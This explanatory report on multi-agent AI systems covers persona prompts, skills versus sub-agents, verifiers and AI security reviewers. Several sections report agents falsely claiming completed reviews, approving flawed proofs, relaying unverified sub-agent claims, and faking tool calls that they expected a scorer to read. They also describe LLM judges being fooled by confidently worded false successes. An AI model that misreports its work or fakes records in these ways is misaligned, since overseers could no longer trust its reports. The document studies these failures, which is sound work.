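Detecting small effects also requires large tests. A fall in accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% reaches twice its standard error only when each version answers about 1,300 questions, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. Agent benchmarks with 50 or 100 tasks are too small to detect a difference of that size, so most of the evidence on personas comes from models answering questions without tools.

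### Persona prompts and accuracy

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) summarises the usual intuition that a persona puts the task in context and so activates the more relevant part of what the model knows. A model has learned from text by physicists and by people who misremember physics, so "you are a physicist" might shift its answers towards what physicists would write.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions. Adding a persona to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, did not improve accuracy.

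The version published in 2024 adds that accuracy rises significantly if one picks the best persona for each question after seeing the answers, but automatic methods of picking the persona beforehand often did no better than picking at random. Luck alone could produce this pattern. If ten personas each have an independent 30% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets it right, even though none is better than the others. An orchestrator has to write the job title before it sees the answer, so it can't get this gain.

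Personas change what models write. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared the effects of 162 personas and 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. On all five datasets, the results varied more between personas than between rewordings.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Principled Personas* (2025), which reports that expert personas often helped or maintained performance and occasionally harmed it. Because this result groups ties with improvements, the average benefit could still be small. In the same tests, irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. This is a reason to leave an invented biography out of a role file.

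However, *Prompting Science Report 4*, published in December 2025 by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton business school, found that personas such as "a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic benchmarks. The six models tested included GPT-4o and o4-mini, according to *Basil et al 2025*, a set of reading notes on the study. Giving a model the persona of an expert in the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and the persona of a layperson, young child or toddler often did.

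A persona can make a model perform below its ability, but there is much less evidence that it can make a model perform above it. A plausible reason is that current models try to answer correctly by default. Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that when language models first came out, people assumed personas would really help, "but it matters less today".

### Better style, worse recall

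Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, suggest that the results are mixed because a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. They tested 12 personas on six models, including small open ones such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

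By contrast, long expert personas improved scores in five of eight categories on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks in which a language model grades answers out of ten. The largest gains were in extracting information from a text (+0.65) and in science and engineering (+0.60). Scores fell for coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the smaller changes mean little. In one case, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but began miscounting the outcomes when given a mathematician persona.

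A long "safety monitor" persona raised models' refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%, while a short version raised it by only 8.9 points. Longer personas improved refusals and formatting more than short ones did, but they also did more damage to recall.

Hu and colleagues also tested the most important control for specialists, an expert persona from the wrong field. With the ordinary Qwen model, the matching expert generally beat a random one in its own field, although most personas lowered the overall score. With two reasoning models, almost any persona improved performance in reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert had no advantage. The researchers conclude that the extra text helped these models, not the expertise. The result for reasoning models is probably more relevant because most agents now run on them, though both models tested were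 small and from an early generation.

A later study, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), found a similar trade-off in longer answers. It compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions, with 38 expert roles in six domains. Overall differences were small. Expert roles made answers seem more expert and better structured but less clear and direct. They worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. A better method of matching roles to questions improved the results but did not remove the trade-off. The questions were synthetic, and the study covered few models.

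Hu and colleagues note that the science persona added no facts but produced a structure closer to what the grading model expected. The reader of a sub-agent's report is usually also a language model, so an orchestrator may rate a polished report higher than its findings justify.

None of these studies tested agents that can open files and run programs. Such agents rely less on recall, so a persona may do less harm. But there is no good reason to expect a job title to help an agent find bugs, and Basil and colleagues advise users to focus on task-specific instructions instead.

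### Instructions, documents, tools and models

There is better evidence that instructions help, although few experiments isolate their effect. ASPEC's specialists raised its scores, but their prompts combined an identity with a method and working principles. Comparing the two sizes of Conductor comes closer to isolating the effect of instructions, because both sizes chose the same workers and, according to Nielsen and colleagues, differed in the quality of their instructions.

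An instruction helps most when the model wouldn't have done what it says anyway. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* therefore recommends testing a set of instructions by running the same tasks with and without it. If a newer model passes without the instructions, they are no longer necessary. A checklist that reminds a model of SQL injection may soon become unnecessary, but one that lists a company's own deployment rules probably won't.

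Selected documents can supply facts that role-play would not produce, such as the December deadline for the old login path. Ruan and colleagues' experiment on context is weak evidence that careful selection helps. Format matters too. Wix found that agents finished 31% faster with documentation prepared for them than with skills, but used 29% fewer tokens with skills. Its engineers also noticed that official guidelines could make an agent explore less.

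Changing the model has a much larger measured effect. In AOrchestra's GAIA tests, the choice of sub-agent model alone changed accuracy by up to 19 points. Swapping models isn't a perfectly clean ablation either, because a prompt written for one model can handicap another. In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, written at Anthropic, Shazal and Koen (2026) note that a smaller model often needs instructions that a larger one infers, and that the larger one may strictly follow a rule the smaller one was ignoring. They recommend adjusting the prompt for each candidate model before ruling it out.

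Removing a tool from an agent guarantees that the agent can't use it. Claude Code's built-in Explore sub-agent, for example, searches code with read-only tools. It always ran on Haiku, a cheaper model, until Anthropic changed it to use the main conversation's model, up to Opus. Explore has no special expertise in searching, but it is useful because it keeps search results out of the main context and can't edit anything.

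Further training can change the ability itself. For example, a developer could train a model on security reports and use it as the reviewer. In PRISM, a more modest system from Hu and colleagues, the model answers questions with and without each persona, judges which answer is better, and keeps the cases where the persona helped. The system then trains a small set of added weights on those cases, along with a gate that switches the weights off for questions where a persona would do harm. Hu and colleagues report that this improves style and safety while maintaining accuracy. But all the training material comes from the model itself, so the method improves how the model responds without adding any knowledge of security.

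### One agent that loads skills

If most of a specialist's benefit comes from its instructions and documents, a single agent can load them without a separate sub-agent. A skill is a package of instructions and files that an agent loads only when it needs them. The agent first sees a short description of each skill, and when it picks one, the program adds the full text to the context. Tool search works the same way for tool definitions.

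Suppose a company has 40 skills of 3,000 tokens each, and each skill has a 100-token description. Putting all the skills in the prompt in full would take 120,000 tokens. If the agent loads skills only when it needs them, it starts with 4,000 tokens of descriptions and adds 3,000 for each skill it uses.

In the release review, a single agent would load the security checklist, do that review, then load the performance checklist. It would keep what it learned, but also every log from the security review. Skills keep unused instructions out of the context, but they don't remove the clutter that the work produces.

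Loading a skill takes an extra model call. Shazal and Koen suggest putting instructions in the system prompt if at least a third of requests need them, and in skills otherwise. Critical rules, such as legal limits or a customer's allergies, should always be in the system prompt, because the agent might not load a skill that contains them.

An agent may fail to load a skill it needs. PagerDuty's engineers saw this when they compared splitting their coding standards into separate skills by subject with keeping them together. Quality was the same when the agent loaded the right skill, but in a handful of trials it loaded none and worked without the standards. The output doesn't indicate when this has happened. If the standards are in a sub-agent's role file, they are loaded whenever the sub-agent runs, but the orchestrator may still fail to call it.

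### Anthropic's advice to use fewer sub-agents

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic published an article by Diane Sarkis that recommends this design to many business customers. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes companies where each team builds its own sub-agent and a central team adds an orchestrator on top, so the system ends up resembling the company's organisation chart. One customer-facing agent had about a dozen specialists, which made it slow and inconsistent in tone.

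The article lists several problems with such systems. Handovers lose details and add delay, and hundreds of overlapping sub-agents can accumulate without clear owners. Teams add contradictory rules to a shared prompt, which Anthropic calls "the Frankenprompt". Each team also tests only its own subtask, so nobody measures the whole system.

Anthropic gives three reasons for preferring a single agent with skills. First, an agent that has seen the results of every earlier step can connect those results better than one that reads summaries. Second, loading instructions on demand avoids the overlong prompts that led many teams to split the work. Third, models since Opus 4.5, from late 2025, can do far more than most teams expected.

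It keeps sub-agents in three situations:

- A single agent gets measurably worse because its context is too full.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, with fresh contexts that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose the right tools, or its system prompt contains conflicting instructions.

Little measured evidence has been published. Anthropic reports that in several companies' systems, a single agent with skills "frequently outperformed" both sub-agents and one long prompt on quality, often at lower cost and with less delay. It names no customers and gives no scores, task counts or costs for these comparisons. Shazal and Koen's guide, which the October article cites as its source, gives no scores either and makes the stronger claim that the single agent won "consistently". The only figure for a direct comparison is that one customer's system ran roughly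 twice as fast with a single agent.

Merging sub-agents can break tasks that worked before. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a support agent that became faster after the merger but answered a question about a delivery date without the lookup that the shipping specialist would have done. Anthropic therefore recommends first building a test set, starting with about ten good examples, then merging one sub-agent at a time and checking which tasks change from pass to fail. It also recommends running each task several times, because one regression appeared in only one of two runs.

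Anthropic has conflicting commercial interests. It sells the platform that these agents run on, and the article promotes its migration kit, but customers who use fewer tokens also pay it less. Selection is a bigger problem, because the article is about deployments that benefited from merging, and many of them began with an unusually bad division of work.

The advice also applies only partly to on-demand specialists. An orchestrator that creates a security reviewer for one task and then discards it doesn't leave behind hundreds of agents without owners, but its handovers can still lose details, and each sub-agent still has to gather context. Many of Anthropic's examples are customer conversations, where a return may involve the order history, the current cart and the catalogue together. A search through a large codebase is easier to separate from the rest of the task, and Shazal and Koen accept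 sub-agents for that kind of research.

### When there are too many skills

A single agent with a library of skills has to choose the right one, which gets harder as the library grows. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) treats each specialist in a multi-agent system as a skill and compiles the whole system into one agent, so that choosing among skills replaces communication between agents. The agent chose accurately until the library reached a critical size, and then its accuracy fell sharply. Similarity between skills was central to the decline, so the number of skills alone doesn't determine the limit.

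*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, puts the decline in that study at roughly 64 to 128 skills. It also describes a test in which realistic but irrelevant skills erased the benefit of carefully chosen ones, and another in which agents loaded skills at similar rates whether or not the right skill was present or even needed. In libraries of 80,000 skills, names and descriptions weren't enough to choose well, so the search had to cover the skills' full text.

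Predefined specialists have much the same problem, since an orchestrator also chooses them by their descriptions. The public collection that includes php-pro has over 100 specialists, which is in the range where skill selection failed. Grouping them would shorten each list, but similar specialists would end up in the same group, so the hardest choices would remain. On-demand specialisation avoids the list, but the orchestrator then has to write good instructions itself instead of using tested ones.

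### Where separate specialists still make sense

The documentation for Anthropic's agent software, *Subagents in the SDK*, lists specialised instructions as a reason to use sub-agents, because a sub-agent can have its own instructions without adding them to the main prompt. Skills can now do the same without a second agent, so a separate agent is justified only if it does something that skills can't.

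Separate agents can keep conflicting instructions apart. A programmer might be told to make the smallest change that passes the tests, and a reviewer to assume the change is wrong and look for proof. If one agent loads both sets of instructions, the first stays in its context while it tries to follow the second. A separate reviewer starts with only its own. This separation is useful when each set of instructions is right for its own job. If two teams have written incompatible rules about tone or refunds, separate agents hide the contradiction from the company, and customers still get inconsistent treatment.

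Another reason to use specialists is that a single agent may have too many tools. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic's article reports that agents choose tools less well once the prompt contains 30 to 50 tool definitions. With ten specialists that have ten tools each, an orchestrator would choose among ten descriptions instead of 100 tools. Tool search achieves something similar with one agent, so a designer should try it first. Specialists make more sense when the tools fall into groups that are rarely needed for the same task, such as database administration and image editing.

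The strongest argument for separate specialist agents is that they can have different permissions, and it holds even if they are no more capable. Loading a skill adds instructions but doesn't remove tools. An agent that reviews, edits and deploys code needs permission for all three and normally keeps it throughout. With sub-agents, the reviewer can have read-only access while only the deployment agent has the password for the live server. A program could change a single agent's tools at each stage, but the agent's context would still contain whatever it had read earlier, including any confidential data or malicious instructions. A separate agent doesn't have to be given that material.

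## How sub-agents reduce or spread false statements

A sub-agent that starts without another agent's context can check that agent's work without inheriting its mistakes. It can also make new mistakes and pass them to an orchestrator that cannot detect them. Whether a sub-agent reduces or spreads false statements depends partly on what kind they are, because different kinds need different checks.

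### Invented facts, unsupported claims and false reports

An invented fact is a false statement about the world, such as a warning about a flaw that a software library never had. An unsupported claim misdescribes something the agent could open and read, as when a security reviewer writes that the login function escapes user input when it doesn't. A false report of completion misdescribes the agent's own work, as when the reviewer claims to have read every caller of the function but opened only half of them.

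Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 measures these separately. On AA-Omniscience, a set of questions that a model must answer from memory, Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. Both could rise because Opus 5 declined to answer less often. A study that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether hallucination fell. For the other two kinds of false statement, Anthropic found Opus 5 about as truthful as its recent models or more so. It also reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to misdescribe its inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

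Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, treat false reports of completion as separate from hallucination. An agent that invents a fact may lack the information to recognize the error, but when an agent claims to have read 100 files after opening only 41, its context contains the evidence that the claim is false.

### How delegation can remove false statements

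Delegation can reduce false statements by narrowing the context, because a sub-agent with one file and one question has less irrelevant text to mix up with the relevant text. But a narrow context does not guarantee accuracy. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a mathematical proof with a planted error and asked it to sign off the proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, as though the file contained that version. In those runs it also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none.

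An orchestrator can also give each claim to a separate sub-agent, which looks up the evidence for it. If a draft security report makes ten claims about ten places in the code, a single agent that checks them in turn has nine sets of search results in its context by the time it reaches the last. Ten sub-agents can each open one place and return the lines that support or contradict the claim. Those lines are more useful than a bare "confirmed" because the orchestrator can compare them with the claim. This works for claims about code and documents, but it is less useful for predictions, such as how a database query will perform next year, because the sub-agent has no source to look up.

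Finally, the orchestrator can give the draft to a verifier that didn't write it. One reason is Anthropic's observation that Claude prefers its own findings. The benefit depends on how many errors the verifier catches that the author would have missed.

### How delegation can add them

Summaries can turn a true report into a false one. Suppose the security reviewer writes "no injection risk in the 14 callers I read; six not read", and the orchestrator tells the user there is no injection risk. Neither agent invented anything, but the user now believes the six unread callers are safe, which nobody checked.

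An orchestrator often can't tell when a sub-agent's report is wrong, because the evidence stays in the sub-agent's context. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare the draft safety assessment with internal records. In its review, Mythos 5 mentioned preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to include sub-agents in future assessments, but gave no figures.

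Agents can also repeat each other's errors. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how one agent's false claim can become a consensus as others repeat and endorse it, and how well-connected agents spread errors as well as facts. In a system with sub-agents, the best-connected agent is the orchestrator. If it puts a false claim into ten handovers, all ten reports may agree with it, but that agreement isn't evidence that the claim is true, because the reports share the same source. A sub-agent can catch such an error if it checks the claim itself, as one did in AOrchestra's museum run.

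*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) studies chains in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's context. Its experiments insert a false statement and track whether later agents amplify it or recover. System design seems to affect how much errors grow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they grow 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator.

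### The arithmetic of reports and verifiers

Suppose ten sub-agents each report on one caller of the login function, and each report is 95% likely to be right. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that probability to 95% would require each report to be about 99.5% likely to be right. A single agent that makes the same ten claims at the same error rate has the same chance of getting them all right, but it has the code for all ten callers in its context and may notice that two of its claims conflict.

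A verifier lowers the error rate by rejecting some of the wrong answers, though it will reject some correct ones too. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers the verifier catches and f the share of correct answers it rejects, the error rate among accepted answers is

w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)].

The table starts with 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and assumes that every verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the correct answers it sees.

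| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Catches 70% of errors | 6 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Shares the author's blind spots, catches 30% | 14 | 72 | 16.3% |
| Two in a row, with independent errors, each catching 70% | 1.8 | 64.8 | 2.7% |
| Two in a row, the second blind to whatever the first missed | 6 | 64.8 | 8.5% |

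The weak verifier does more harm than one would expect from its 16.3%. Eight of the 14 answers it rejects are correct, so an author that rewrites every rejected answer will rewrite more good answers than bad ones. The setup in the last row does worse than one good verifier, because the second check catches no new errors and rejects more correct answers. Adding reviewers therefore helps only if they make different mistakes.

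### Debate and voting

The best-known attempt to make models correct each other is multi-agent debate, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) traces to work by Du and colleagues in 2023. Several copies of a model answer the same question, then repeatedly read each other's answers and revise their own. The system usually takes the most common final answer.

This combines debating with having several attempts to choose from. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two by also taking a vote before any debate. They used five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. The table shows average accuracy for two small models from 2024.

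| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds, everyone reads everyone | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| The same, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate, two rounds, through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting scored higher than debate, using five answers per question where two rounds of debate used 15. With Qwen, this lead comes entirely from the arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting leads by about two and a half percentage points even without arithmetic.

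Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which each agent keeps a tally of points for every possible answer. Suppose an agent has given the correct answer 6 points out of 10, so its belief in that answer is 60%. It then reads answers from five agents like itself and adds one point to the tally for each answer it reads. On average, three of the five are correct, which brings the correct answer to 9 points out of 15, still 60%. Reading other agents' answers moves each agent's belief up or down at random but doesn't change it on average, so the belief is a martingale. By contrast, when five independent agents choose between two possible answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.

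In this model, agents count answers and ignore arguments. In a real debate, an agent might point out a mistake that the others can check. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* cites a 2024 study in which debate exposed factual errors that a single model would have passed on, but it also cites evidence of agents giving in to social pressure and agreeing on a wrong answer. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence, but a system can do that only if it has some way to tell which answers are correct.

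The version closest to an orchestrator has a central agent that reads the others' answers and writes a new one. This version did worse than a single agent. Both models are small and old, so the result may be weak evidence about current orchestrators, but it shows that an agent can produce a bad answer by combining good ones.

These results all measure accuracy on questions with short answers, not hallucination. Majority voting doesn't work on free-form security reports. An orchestrator could have agents vote on a narrow question, such as whether a particular line allows SQL injection, but this helps only if they don't all misread the line in the same way.

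### Verifiers at equal cost

A verifier uses tokens that the agent writing the answer could have used to think longer or check its own work. Tran and Kiela tested a related design in which several workers answer independently and a judge picks the best answer. With a total budget of 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 31.0% across their four models and two sets of questions, while a single agent with the same budget averaged 39.0%.

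This is evidence against dividing a very small budget, but only weak evidence against verifiers, because each worker had just a fraction of that budget and the judge chose between answers without looking anything up. In a more useful experiment, an agent would finish a code change, and researchers would compare having it reread the change with having a fresh agent check it using the same number of tokens. They would count false statements as well as bugs. Neither Tran and Kiela nor Choi and colleagues ran such a test, so the advantage of a separate verifier over self-checking remains plausible but unproven.

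### False reports of completion

The best measurements of how sub-agents affect false statements concern agents' reports that they have finished a job. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five review jobs of 100 to 519 files each, including a security audit and a release check. They ran eight commercial models in their makers' agent programs and four open models in Claude Code. Every job fitted into the context window of every commercial model, so a lack of space couldn't explain why a commercial model skipped a file.

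A program checked the record of tool calls and counted a file as touched if a line found only in that file had entered the context of the main agent or a sub-agent. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read the full source of a billing service, about 100 files. It had touched 41 of them and missed all four planted defects, including the service's storage of full card numbers.

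In a separate experiment, the researchers told six of the models either to do all the work themselves or to use sub-agents for substantial parts of it. Each condition had 600 runs.

| Measure | Sub-agents forbidden | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with untouched files | 342 | 195 |
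| Explicit false claims, share of all runs | 34.5% | 16.3% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

A report is misleading if it falsely claims completeness or doesn't mention the gap. The share of all runs in the second-to-last row is calculated from the counts of incomplete runs.

With sub-agents, a user was less likely to receive a misleading report, mainly because more of the reviews were complete. But when files went unread, the agent was less likely to admit it. The number of runs in which it admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12. The orchestrator may not have known what its sub-agents had skipped. Or sub-agents may have completed the reviews in which the agent would otherwise have admitted a gap, so that those still incomplete were the ones in which it was less likely to be honest. The experiment can't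 separate these explanations.

The experiment also can't show that sub-agents were necessary for the improvement. Agents chose when to stop, with no common limit on tokens, and those with helpers read much more. A single agent told to keep a list of unread files might have done as well. The benefit also varied by model, with incomplete reviews falling from 28 to six for Opus 5 but only from 75 to 64 for GPT-5.6-terra. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary tasks.

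Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly the cause, because a grader that sees only the final report may score one that looks complete above one that admits a gap. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI had tried to correct this by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

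### Verifiers that only read

An orchestrator could have a verifier read the full record of a sub-agent's work instead of just the report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well models do this. The main data were 9,876 recorded customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, in which an agent changes bookings, orders or accounts in a database. A false success is a conversation in which the agent claims to have done something, such as issuing a refund, but the final database state shows that the task failed.

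Five models judged a sample of the conversations. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confidently worded claims. They were also worse than guessing at telling false successes from honest failures, because they rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious than agents that wrongly claimed success.

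A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each method could flag 10% of the conversations for a person to check, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It is therefore better suited to a company with thousands of similar cases than to an orchestrator that creates a new specialist for each task.

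The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better. They also had no access to the database, where a single lookup would often have been enough to decide. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated user could check the result independently. Advani treats this difference as only an observation, because telecom is a single domain and differs from the others in other ways too.

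### What makes a verifier independent

Running the code gives the most independent check, because the result doesn't depend on any model's opinion. If the performance optimiser reports that its query is 30% faster, a verifier with the benchmark tool can time both versions again. The verifier should use tests that the optimiser couldn't change, since an agent that misinterprets the requirement may write a test with the same error.

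When a claim is about code that is hard to run, the verifier should open the source and quote the lines it relied on. In the proof reviews, reviewers replaced the actual text with the text they expected. Quoting makes that substitution harder, and a program can check that the quoted lines exist.

Using a different model as the judge may help because models trained differently are less likely to miss the same errors. But this isn't enough on its own. Advani's five judges came from four developers and assessed agents from several others, and all five did badly.

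Hiding the author's reasoning from the verifier keeps it from swaying the verifier's judgment. Cognition found that its reviewer worked best without shared context, and Cursor used three kinds of reviewer that saw different amounts of the work. In Advani's test, removing the agent's closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64 but slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's, so the benefit may be small when the verifier can't look anything up. The verifier still needs the user's requirements, because a reviewer that wasn't told about the December deadline may reject the old login path as dead code.

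False reports of completion are the easiest to check, because the program that runs the tools already has a record of every file the agents opened. It can compare that record with the list of files in the task and send the orchestrator the differences, without using a model. The agents must not be able to edit this record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents that faked them expected a scorer to read the transcripts.

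## Security reviewers and performance optimisers in practice

A performance optimiser can test its own result by timing the program, but a security reviewer has no equally easy way to tell whether it has missed a flaw. This difference shows how much a specialist depends on being able to check its own work.

### What a security reviewer does

In the release review, the security reviewer first reads the change and the code around it. It then looks for places where outside data enters the program, such as the email field on the login page, and follows that data through each function to any operation where the data could do harm, such as the database query. If a necessary check is missing on the way, the reviewer notes a possible flaw, naming the input, the path and the missing check. Next it tries to confirm the flaw, ideally with a harmless test that fails if the program accepts input it should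 reject. Finally, it reports the flaw with its location, its likely consequences and a suggested repair. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes dividing an audit into stages in a similar way to limit hallucinations.

Skipping the confirmation can lead reviewers to accept a flaw that doesn't exist. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them ordered to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single practical test showed that it did not.

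### False alarms and missed flaws

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds. Suppose a release contains ten real flaws and a developer needs ten minutes to check each finding:

| Reviewer | Findings | Real flaws among them | Precision | Recall | Checking time per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% | 13 minutes |
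| Thorough | 60 | 9 | 15% | 90% | 67 minutes |
| Thorough, with a verifier | 18 | 8 | 44% | 80% | 23 minutes |

The thorough reviewer finds three more flaws than the cautious one, but the developer spends ten hours checking its findings instead of 80 minutes. The verifier in the last row rejects 41 of the 51 false alarms but also rejects one real flaw. This cuts the checking time to three hours.

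Precision and recall are hard to measure together. Measuring precision requires an expert to check every finding, while measuring recall requires a list of all the flaws, which nobody has for real software. Most studies therefore measure one or the other.

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) measured precision on 11 large open-source web applications. The company's security researchers checked more than 400 findings by hand. Claude Code found 46 real flaws with a precision of 14%, or about six false alarms for each real flaw, and Codex found 21 with a precision of 18%. Results also varied between runs. The same prompt on one application gave 3, then 6, then 11 findings. Semgrep sells a competing scanner, and the models date from mid-2025, but *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026)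 also found that three open models each flagged a good deal of harmless code.

False alarms also waste other people's time. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the curl project permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### How many real flaws agents find

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured recall on 265 past changes to nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all had introduced a vulnerability that was later fixed. Each agent received the change, its description and the repository, with no hint about the flaw. A judge model gave credit only for a finding that explained the cause of the vulnerability.

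Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not differ significantly from Grok. These are good results for a single pass over a change, although the agents ran only once per task and the researchers did not measure precision.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. For example, all eight agents commented on the right file in a nine-line change to curl that left the program using memory it had already released, but four of them described a memory leak and the three GPT agents described a logic error. A developer who acted on those reports might repair something else and leave the vulnerability in place. Such errors are also a reason to distrust benchmarks that give credit for naming the right file. When the agents reviewed repaired versions of the changes, over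 nine in ten of the reports with any findings still named a file where the flaw had been.

The share of flaws found fell from about seven in ten when the cause lay in one file to under four in ten when it lay in five or more. Giving each file to a separate reviewer could lower that share further.

Using more models helped only up to a point. Three of the leading agents together found about nine in ten flaws, but all eight together still missed 23. Some flaws are hard for every current model. If the agents' misses had been independent, the eight together would probably have found every flaw.

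*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes a smaller test at Airbnb, using flaws the company had confirmed in its own code. In one version, the agent reviewed the change that introduced the flaw, and in the other it searched a repository that already contained it.

| Model | Found when reviewing the change (40 cases) | Found when searching the repository (49 cases) |
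|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

All three models acted as a security engineer when reviewing both changes and repositories, but their instructions differed. For changes, they were instructed to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. For repositories, they were instructed to map every entry point, trace data from users and check access controls, and they made about twice as many tool calls. Opus 4.7 reviewed 12 of the 40 changes without opening a file. The method in the instructions may therefore matter more than the role, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

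Models given the same role also reasoned differently. In one case, Sonnet noticed code that bypassed an access check but called it an unconventional style, while GPT-5.5 recognised that unauthorised users could use it to perform a privileged operation. The samples are small, and GPT-5.5 also served as the judge. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on changes is clearly more than chance.

### Security harnesses and teams of reviewers

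A harness is the program that supplies a model's tools and runs its loop. Yang and colleagues compared two security harnesses with a general coding harness running the same model. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it returned more empty reports. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it produced more findings and cost about ten times as much. Replacing GPT-5.6 sol with GPT-6 sol in the general harness raised recall by 20 points. For a user who can afford only one upgrade, a newer model looks like the better choice.

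Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* recommends comparing tools by cost per real finding rather than per scan. GPT-5.6 sol cost about $1.30 for each known flaw it found when run in the general harness and $7.90 in Codex Security. Codex Security could still be a good product, because a reviewer that reports fewer findings may have better precision, which the experiment didn't measure.

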